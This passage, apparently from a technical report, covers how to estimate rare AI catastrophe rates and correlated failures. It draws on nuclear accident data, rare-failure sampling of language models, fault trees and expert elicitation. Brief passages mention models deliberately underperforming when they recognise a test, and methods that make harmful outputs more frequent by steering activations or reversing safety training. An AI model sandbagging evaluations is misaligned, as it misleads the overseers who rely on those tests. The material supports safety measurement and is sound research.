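| Separate rates, moderately different (α = 1, β = 100) | 82% | 0.0096 | 0.019 | 0.0096 |
| Separate rates, very different (α = 0.1, β = 10) | 85% | 0.0071 | 0.079 | 0.0071 |

A clean record is almost equally likely under all three priors, so it can't show which one is right. The estimates after four clean years are also similar. But if A had a catastrophe, the estimate for A would range from 0.017 to 0.079 depending on the prior, and the estimate for the other developers would either double or stay the same. Regulators would have to decide whether to restrict only A or every developer, and their decision would depend largely on which prior they used.

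Less serious incidents can help to estimate how much risk differs between developers. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses the rest of the world's accident record as the prior for one country, scaled by a factor κ. If the country has half as many minor incidents as expected from the record elsewhere, κ is 0.5, and each reactor-year elsewhere counts as two. Raju applies this value to France only as an illustration. Combining five large releases of radioactivity in 13,373 reactor-years elsewhere with none in France's 1,874 gives an average estimate of one per 4,800 reactor-years. The French record alone, with a flat prior, would give one per 1,900.

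For AI, κ could be estimated from each developer's near misses, but those counts partly reflect how hard each developer looks. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins. If a competitor searched no transcripts and so reported no break-ins, it would look safer by this method. The method also assumes that a developer with half as many near misses has half as many catastrophes, which nobody can check yet.

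### Checking the methods against nuclear accidents

Nuclear power has had enough accidents to test engineers' predictions of how often they happen. Engineers make these predictions using probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core and calculates the chance of each. Raju compared manufacturers' and operators' estimates for three new reactor designs with the worldwide record through 2012. The estimates ranged from one core-damage accident in 10 million reactor-years to one in 1.4 million. The actual rate was eight in 15,247 reactor-years, or one in 1,906, which is roughly 700 to 5,000 times the predicted rate.

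Raju calculated a chance of about 5 in a trillion trillion that the most pessimistic of the three estimates was right. Even if safety improved exponentially with experience, the chance was still negligible. The comparison is less decisive than these figures suggest, because it uses accidents at old reactors to judge new designs. In modelling improvements in safety, Raju also assumed that they could not exceed a factor of 50.

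The gap is much smaller for older plants. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, quote engineering estimates of 2 to 9 per 100,000 reactor-years for American reactors. In their precursor study, Wheatley and colleagues count only five accidents as full core damage, which gives an actual rate of 33 per 100,000 reactor-years, about 4 to 17 times the estimates.

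Shared causes explain part of the gap. Raju gives the example of Fukushima Daiichi's 13 backup generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year and they failed independently, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Specialists defend the method by saying that many assessments covered only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, as Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette acknowledge in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). But if external factors account for 95% of the risk, as Sornette and Ayoub say in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (2022), those assessments left out most of it.

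The same problem occurs outside nuclear power. Raju also cites Boeing's estimate that the batteries on its 787 aircraft would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. They did so twice in the first 52,000.

Precursors give a more favourable picture of recent reactors. Wheatley and colleagues estimate from American precursors that the core-damage rate fell about a hundredfold after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, to below one in 10,000 reactor-years. This rate is close to current engineering estimates, but the agreement is only partly independent evidence, because the precursor study's probabilities of escalation come from the same kind of engineering model. If the models omit a shared cause, both estimates will be too low.

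### How one accident changes the estimate

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used four models to estimate the rate of core meltdowns just before and just after Fukushima. They included experimental reactors and counted Fukushima as one accident, for a total of ten.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima (one per so many reactor-years) | Rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1,600 | 1,500 | 8% |
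| Gamma-Poisson, with a prior from engineering estimates | 2,500 | 2,300 | 8% |
| Steady improvement over time | 103,000 | 31,000 | 3.3 times as high |
| Drifting rate, with recent years counting most | 22,600 | 510 | 44 times as high |

The drifting-rate model is similar to a shared yearly effect that persists, because the rates for all reactors move together. Evidence loses about 19% of its weight each year, so a ten-year-old observation counts for 13% as much as a new one. The long quiet period before 2011 lowered the estimate sharply, and one accident raised it back to about its 1980 level. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model because the data contradict the assumption that each year is independent. Their abstract gives the increase in the estimate as a factor of ten rather than 44.

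An analyst who assumes a constant accident rate would barely change their estimate after Fukushima, while one who lets the rate drift over time would conclude that decades of progress had disappeared. The two would disagree even more after a first AI catastrophe, because the AI industry has far fewer years of experience.

The rate also depends on how severe an accident must be to count. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) puts the chance of an accident within five years at 14% for the top level of the official scale and 67% for level 4 or above. These correspond to about 0.03 and 0.22 accidents a year.

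Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used cost instead, and found 0.002 to 0.003 events above $20 million per reactor-year, or about one a year worldwide. After 1980, the share of these events that exceeded a cost of x million dollars was approximately

(x / 20)^(−0.55)

By this formula, about 0.9% of such events would cost more than $100 billion. This is another way to estimate the chance of escalation, but the result is very sensitive to the exponent. Earlier studies found exponents of 0.6 to 0.8, and with 0.7 the figure falls to 0.26%. The formula may also understate the worst cases, because the largest accidents appeared to follow a separate, more extreme pattern.

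Fewer or milder incidents don't necessarily mean fewer disasters. The median cost of these nuclear events fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but extreme losses became relatively more common. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events. If AI developers get better at stopping small incidents, precursor counts could likewise fall while the largest risks remain.

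### One tsunami, three meltdowns

The 2011 tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. An analyst could count this as one accident or three, depending on which rate they want to estimate. The table uses Raju's list of accidents at commercial reactors.

| Type of accident | Fukushima as three | Fukushima as one |
|---|---|---|
| Any core damage | 8 accidents, one per 1,906 reactor-years | 6 accidents, one per 2,541 reactor-years |
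| Large release of radioactivity | 5 accidents, one per 3,049 reactor-years | 3 accidents, one per 5,082 reactor-years |

Raju argues that counting three events is correct for a rate per reactor, because all three reactors contribute to the total operating time. By the same reasoning, if one fault caused catastrophes at three AI developers, the per-developer rate should include all three. The industry-wide rate counts occasions, so it should include them as one.

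The three Fukushima meltdowns followed one tsunami, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent makes the most pessimistic engineering estimate in Raju's comparison look about 600,000 times less likely to be right than counting them as one event does. The estimate is almost certainly too low for the historical fleet either way, so Raju's conclusion still holds. With only a few AI catastrophes to count, the same mistake could reverse the conclusion.

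Fukushima is also the only accident on the list that damaged several reactors at once. Three of the eight damaged reactors were there, which corresponds to a beta factor of 0.375. Such an accident happened once in the 57 years from 1955 to 2011, so the joint rate is about 0.018 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0004 to 0.1. Even with more than 15,000 reactor-years of data, the joint rate is uncertain by a factor of more than 200.

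## Testing models for rare failures

Nuclear engineers learn about accident rates mainly by waiting for accidents to happen. AI developers can get evidence about rare failures much faster, because they can run a model a million times before releasing it. If testers give the same tasks to several developers' models, the results also show how often the models fail on the same ones.

The main obstacle to measuring rare failures is the number of tests required. Measuring a failure rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 observed failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers, that means about 10 million answers, and a person or program has to check every one. Developers usually stop much sooner. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra, which lists a failure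 rate of 0.0% in one test. That figure could be rounded from one in 3,000 or one in three billion.

### Making failures common enough to count

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it complied at least once with 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

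Importance sampling measures such rare answers without drawing 10,000 of them. The tester draws k answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × sum over all failing answers of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely as under the original model. Among 500 answers, about 50 will be harmful. The tester counts each as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

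Angell and colleagues steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. Too much steering makes the estimate unreliable because a few answers then receive nearly all the weight. They reduce this problem by mixing the steered model with the original, or by steering only the first few words. The estimates generally matched counts from 10,000 answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 answers contain only about one failure, so the comparison is a weak check on the lowest estimates.

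The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so outside testers can't apply it to a closed model without the developer's help. Small changes in wording can also greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter.

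### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for variation between queries by measuring the probability p that each test query produces a failure. They then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that −ln(−ln p) for the worst query should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

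Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under a straight-line extrapolation it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 10^−2.67 (0.2%) for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average.

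Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken too much computation. Importance sampling could make this shortcut unnecessary. The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the test queries, but attackers have a strong incentive to send queries that don't.

### Reversing the safety training

After safety training, a developer has two versions of a model, one from before the training and one from after. Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between them to make failures common again. At each word, their method compares the two versions' probabilities for the next word and pushes the model towards the earlier version, then beyond it. A push of strength −1 gives the safety-trained model, 0 gives the earlier model, and higher values give an exaggerated version of the earlier model.

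To choose a strength, they first generate answers that nobody needs to check and measure how far the model's output has shifted. They then check one batch of 1,024 answers at that strength and extrapolate back:

failure rate at strength b = (failure rate at strength a) × e^((b − a) × s)

Here s is the slope, or how fast the logarithm of the failure rate rises with strength. A single batch is enough to estimate it. The two versions' word probabilities show how quickly each failing answer becomes more likely as the strength increases, and the slope is the average of these speeds over all failing answers.

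In the main example, a model should compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. At a strength of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the failure rate would be about 1.4 in 10,000 before safety training and 3 in 100,000 after it.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. The exceptions matter because the method doesn't reliably show when an estimate is far off. In one coding task, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared in the amplified batch. Importance sampling on that batch gave a rate about 80 times too low, while extrapolation gave one 31% too high. In other tasks, extrapolation gave rates eight times too low or five times too high. All the evidence comes from short pieces of code written by one small model, Qwen3-8B.

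| Method | What it estimates | Accuracy in tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Failure probability for one query | Generally matched counts from 10,000 answers | 10 to 20 times fewer answers |
| Jones and colleagues | Failure probability of the worst query in a large set | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time | Up to about 1,000 times fewer queries |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Failure rate before and after safety training | Within a factor of three for 37 of 41 estimates | About 1,000 checked answers instead of up to hundreds of thousands |

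All three methods need failures that testers can produce or recognise. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed estimating the chance of a catastrophic action without finding a query that causes one. The method would model the range of activity in each layer and calculate how it changes from one layer to the next. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimate would be 0.01^20, or 10^−40.

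That figure holds only if the features are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 1%. At the time, the Center's methods had not outperformed importance sampling. Researchers have since pursued both approaches. For example, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches for rare failures among a model's internal activations, because text is hard to change in small steps.

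### Why separately built models fail together

Models from developers that share nothing can still fail on the same tasks, because some tasks are harder than others for every model. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee derived the size of this effect in 1985 for software that separate teams write to the same specification.

Let q(x) be the probability that a newly built model fails on input x. Once x is fixed, two independently built models fail independently, so both fail with probability q(x)². Writing E for the average over all inputs, the chance that both fail on a random input is E[q²]. The variance of q is defined as E[q²] − (E[q])², so

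P(both fail) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

E[q] is one model's failure rate, and its square is the rate at which two models would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance of q is the extra risk of joint failure that arises because some inputs are harder than others, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose half of all models fail on each of 2% of queries, and none fail on the other 98%. Each model then fails on 1% of queries. If failures were independent, two models would both fail on 0.01% of queries, but in fact they both fail on 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5%. The difference of 0.49 percentage points is the variance, across queries, in the share of models that fail. Five models all fail on 0.02 × 0.5^5, or one query in 1,600, compared with one in ten billion under independence.

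Developers who work in different ways may find different queries hard. If q_A and q_B are the failure probabilities for two developers' methods on a query, the chance that both models fail is E[q_A] × E[q_B] plus the covariance between q_A and q_B. Suppose each developer's models have a 50% chance of failing on each query in a hard 2%, but the two developers share only half of their hard queries. Both models then fail on 0.25% of queries, half as many as before but still 25 times the rate if failures were independent. If the two sets of hard queries didn't overlap, the models would never fail on the same query. Using different methods can therefore make joint failures rarer than they would be if failures were independent, which isn't possible when separate teams use the same method.

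### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities worked separately, using the same specification, to write a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an anti-missile interceptor. The 27 finished programs each passed 200 random tests and were then run on a million more.

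The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four failed on fewer than one test in 1,000. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared failures weren't confined to programs from one university.

In the published counts, an average program failed on about 702 tests in a million. If programs failed independently, two chosen at random would fail together on about 0.5 tests in a million (the square of that rate), but they did so on about 13. Under the Eckhardt-Lee formula, the excess comes from variation in difficulty across tests, which accounts for about 96% of the joint failures. A second program still helped a great deal, because when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test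 only about 2% of the time.

The shared faults were often mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which earlier researchers had used and corrected.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used five agent systems, models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the first 200 tests. Over a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake, even when different companies' models had written them in different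 languages.

Ron and colleagues also had programs vote in groups of three. This cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting mostly removed failures that occurred in only one program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, probably because at least two of their members had the same fault.

### Overlap between developers' models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap could grow as models improve.

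*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code from 12 models on 224 problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, the share rose to 72%. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

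*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At that correlation, the average of the three forecasts is about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts. Part of the correlation may come from the events, since a surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the correlation between human forecasters is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

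| Study | Measure | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | Tests failed by two or more human-written programs | 1,255 | 126 |
| Ron and colleagues | Tests failed by two or more AI-written programs | 429 | 115 |
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |
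| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the possible gain from voting among five programs | 44% | 100% |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Correlation of forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0 |

The last column for Kim and colleagues assumes that models choose at random among the wrong answers, but some wrong answers are common whatever a model's training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by using other models to estimate how strongly each question attracts a particular mistake. An estimate of the joint failure rate should include this effect, because such questions make both models fail whether or not their training is similar. An engineer who wants to know whether more varied training would help should remove it.

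None of these figures can serve as a beta factor for catastrophes, because they describe frequent mistakes. In the copula models, overlap in frequent events revealed little about overlap in extreme ones. Testers could get a better measurement by combining the two kinds of test. They would use importance sampling to estimate each developer's failure probability on the same set of dangerous queries, then multiply the developers' probabilities for each query and average the products across queries.

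Suppose two models each fail on one query in 100,000. If every query is equally risky, both fail on the same query once in ten billion queries. If all the risk comes from one query in 1,000, on which each model fails 1% of the time, both fail once in ten million. The concentration also helps an attacker, because someone who finds a query that worked on one model would have a 1% chance of success per attempt on the other, and a 95% chance within 300 attempts.

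### From queries to years

A failure rate per query is not a catastrophe rate per year. The two are related by

catastrophes per year = queries per year × failure probability per query × chance that a failure causes a catastrophe

Suppose people send a model a million dangerous requests a day and it complies with one in a million, giving about 365 harmful answers a year. If one harmful answer in a million led to a catastrophe, there would be about 0.0004 catastrophes a year. If one in 10,000 did, there would be about 0.04. Better sampling improves only the estimate of how often the model complies. The chance that a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe depends on the attacker's skill, the victim's defences and luck, and is as hard to estimate as the chance that a near miss escalates.

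Agents make the unit of testing less clear, because a single task can last for days and include thousands of actions. Methods designed for single answers would have to cover everything the agent and its surroundings might do in that time. Some catastrophes also don't begin with a model's answer. For example, testing how often a model refuses dangerous requests doesn't show how often thieves steal its weights.

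### How much failure-free testing a low rate requires

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into the limits of testing decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

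Fixing faults during testing doesn't avoid the problem, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

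A test without failures also supports only a short forecast. Under the flat prior described earlier, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another year without failing, unless the analyst has other reasons to trust it.

Dividing the job between several programs doesn't reduce the testing much. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion runs. But confirming this figure by experiment would take about 30 billion joint runs without a common failure, as many as for a single program of that reliability. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments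 can't justify the assumption of independence at such low rates. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards faces the same problem.

### What more computing can repair

More computing can solve part of this problem for AI models. Three billion answers without a failure would put an upper bound of one in a billion on the failure rate, and people already send language models billions of queries a day. Importance sampling reduces the computing needed. With enough answers, testers could also measure how often several developers' models fail on the same rare query.

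If test queries differ from those a model will receive in use, testing more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results apply only to the conditions of the test, because the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another. Running thousands of copies in parallel doesn't vary the conditions they all share. For example, if a flaw appears only after criminals invent a new kind of attack, testing a thousand copies before then provides no evidence about it.

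Errors in checking the answers also limit how accurately testers can measure rare failures. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in a million, and the checking program wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 100 times too high, however many answers the tester collects. If the program instead misses a type of failure that makes up 99% of the total, the measured rate will be 100 times too low. Testers often use another AI model as the judge, and Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept mistakes they would also make.

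Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a model's failure at a task doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately perform badly. The reverse happened in the 2026 break-ins, when some models mistook real companies for simulated ones.

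Using several judges and test methods can reduce these errors, but only if they have different weaknesses. If five developers all use the same judge, and it can't detect a dangerous failure that all their models have, every test will miss it, even if each developer checks a billion answers.

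## Scenario models, expert judgement and insurers' estimates

Testing can show how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but not how often a dangerous answer leads to a catastrophe. Scenario models estimate the remaining steps. An analyst describes one way a catastrophe could happen, divides it into steps and estimates the chance of each step given the steps before it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give a simple version:

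P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three chances are 50%, 2% and 5%, the scenario has a probability of one in 2,000. Nobody has seen the whole scenario happen, but there may be evidence about its parts. For example, testers can measure the capability, and records of past attacks show how often attackers succeed.

The conditions in the formula matter because the steps are rarely independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with an average success rate of 30%. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. But suppose there is a 25% chance that the model is highly capable and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and that otherwise it succeeds at each step only 10% of the time.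 The average success rate for each step is still 30%, but the attack now succeeds 16% of the time.

### A fault tree with a shared supplier

An event tree starts from a first event, such as a break-in, and follows its possible consequences. A fault tree starts from the final outcome and works back to its causes. It connects events through OR gates, where any one input is enough, and AND gates, where all the inputs must happen. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree.

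Suppose two developers, A and B, use the same software supplier. Each has a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe from a fault of its own. There is also a 5% yearly chance that the supplier sends out an update containing malicious code, and each developer's monitoring has a 10% chance of missing the attack that follows. The fault tree for a catastrophe at both developers is

both fail = (A fails) AND (B fails)

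A fails = (fault at A) OR (bad update AND A's monitoring misses the attack)

with the same line for B. An analyst who enters the bad update separately under A and under B treats it as two independent events. Each developer then has a 1.5% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is the square of that. If the analyst enters the update as one event, both developers face it at the same time. The table adds a third version, in which both developers also use the same monitoring product, which misses the attack at both or at neither.

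| How the analyst enters the shared parts | Each developer fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two updates, two monitors | 1.5% | 2.97% | 1 in 4,500 |
| One update, two monitors | 1.5% | 2.92% | 1 in 1,450 |
| One update, one monitor | 1.5% | 2.48% | 1 in 196 |

Entering the update as one event makes a double failure three times as likely, and entering the monitor as one event as well makes it 23 times as likely. The analyst used the same probabilities every time, so checking them individually wouldn't reveal the mistake.

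Analysts can find such weaknesses by listing the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that can cause the outcome. In the first version, the supplier can cause both developers to fail only if four events coincide (two bad updates and two monitoring failures), while in the third, two events are enough. But a fault tree can include only the shared causes that analysts have thought of, so they still need something like a beta factor for the rest.

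### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering into a spreadsheet for assessing an AI system. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to the outside world and the areas of life it could affect. They develop scenarios for each item and assign each scenario a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, so California's threshold of more than 50 deaths falls in the second. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise.

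The spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9 and reports the highest. This keeps one alarming scenario from being averaged away, but nobody can convert the result back into a rate. For example, level 7 covers both a scenario with at least a 1 in 10 chance of killing 700 people and one with about a 1 in a million chance of killing 500 million. Reporting the maximum also ignores the number of scenarios. If fifty independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens is 4.9%, but the spreadsheet reports the same risk level as it would for a single scenario. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method uses their highest estimate, which pushes the result up. There is no reason to expect this to cancel the effect of ignoring the number of scenarios.

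Jackson and colleagues compare two other proposals. In the first, by Murray and colleagues, an analyst estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year by their chance of success and the damage a successful attack would do. The analyst starts with historical figures for attacks without AI, then asks experts how much an AI model would raise each figure, given its scores on relevant tests. The experts answer with ranges, and a Monte Carlo simulation draws thousands of random combinations from them to produce a range for the yearly damage.

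The second proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A shared supplier can appear once and connect to several developers, which avoids the mistake in the first fault tree. However, an event with ten possible causes can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes being present or absent. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

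All these methods depend on somebody imagining the right scenarios. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a permanent process for doing this. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The expected yearly loss is then

expected loss = λ₁ × ξ₁ + λ₂ × ξ₂ + …

where λ is a scenario's yearly rate and ξ is its average cost. A scenario that costs $50 billion and happens once in 1,000 years adds $50 million a year. An analyst who considers only past events leaves this out entirely. Keeping the two groups apart should also help with the opposite error, because underwriters can give a vivid but implausible story a very low rate.

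The precedent for this process is an exercise on terrorism insurance in which the American government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, an event that has never happened. But the insurers didn't have to estimate the probability of the attack, which is the harder part for AI. Carpenter and colleagues' model also assumes that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, which they won't if all the underwriters make the same mistake. Finally, the scenarios must not overlap. If two of them described the same attack on a power grid, the total would include its cost twice.

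Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, addresses the lack of data by borrowing from similar technology. To model AI-driven warehouse robots, an analyst could start with the failure record of ordinary robots and add a small probability ε of a much worse failure:

P(loss above x) = (1 − ε) × P(ordinary loss above x) + ε × P(extreme loss above x)

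The extreme losses come from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the analyst chooses its shape by judgement until data arrive. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000, ordinary losses never reach $1 billion, and the extreme losses follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a scale of $10 million. With a shape parameter of 0.5, the chance of losing more than $1 billion is 1 in 2.6 million. With a shape parameter of 1, it is 1 in 101,000, about 26 times as high. The borrowed data don't affect this result, because data on ordinary robots provide no information about losses that large. Perrier then connects the stages of a business process using copulas or Markov chains (models in which a system moves between states such as normal operation and failure), so this approach also needs assumptions about dependence.

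Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current methods give only a lower bound, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Suppose an analyst's scenarios add up to a 0.4% yearly chance of catastrophe. If they cover 80% of the real risk, the total is 0.5%, but if they cover 20%, it is 2%. The analyst can't tell from the list of scenarios how much risk it leaves out. The experts also doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate, since every added step needs another uncertain number.

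Analysts can check parts of a model even when there are no catastrophes to compare its overall estimate against. Developers already run trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with or without AI, and analysts can use the results to test the model's estimate for that step. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most, and a regulator could act on that result. The match is weaker evidence if the models' numbers come from the same experts.

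### Asking experts about dependence

Where there are no data, experts have to supply the probabilities, including those for shared failures. Asking them for a correlation is a poor way to learn how likely they think shared failures are. Suppose an expert thinks that two developers each have a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, rising to 20% for one if the other has a catastrophe that year. The correlation between the two events is then 0.19. In the factor model described earlier, the same belief corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62 between the developers' scores. An expert who answers "0.6" could mean either correlation, and the two imply very different risks.

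Analysts can avoid this confusion by asking a conditional question, such as "If developer A had a catastrophe this year, what is the chance that B would have one too?" Experts can picture the situation and consider what would cause the second failure. The analyst can also check the answers against each other. If A has a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, B has a 3% chance, and B's chance given a catastrophe at A is 40%, then A's chance given a catastrophe at B must be about 6.7%. An expert who gives 40% for both conditional chances needs to revise at least one answer.

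More questions extend the method to larger groups. Suppose the expert puts the chance of a second failure at 20% after one, a third at 50% after two, a fourth at 70% after three and a fifth at 80% after four. With a 1% chance for the first developer, the chance that all five fail is

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.00056

or about one in 1,800. Pairwise correlations alone couldn't have determined this figure.

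The question should also name the cause, because a catastrophe at A can change an expert's mind about B even if the two share no causes of failure. Suppose an expert believes that failures are independent but doesn't know how dangerous AI is. The expert gives a 90% probability to a yearly risk of 0.1% at every developer and a 10% probability to a risk of 9.1%, for an average of 1%. A catastrophe at A would make the higher risk much more likely and raise the expert's estimate for B to 8.3%. An analyst who took this increase as evidence of shared causes would greatly overestimate the joint rate. A better question is, "If a bad update from this supplier caused a catastrophe at A, what is the chance that it would cause one at B?"

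Adding more experts helps less than it appears to, because many have read the same reports, studied the same test results and worked at the same companies. If the errors of n experts have a correlation of r with each other, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, 22 experts are worth only 1.9 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than two. Agreement among them may then show mostly that they share sources. An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing experts from different fields and asking each of them to list their evidence before any discussion.

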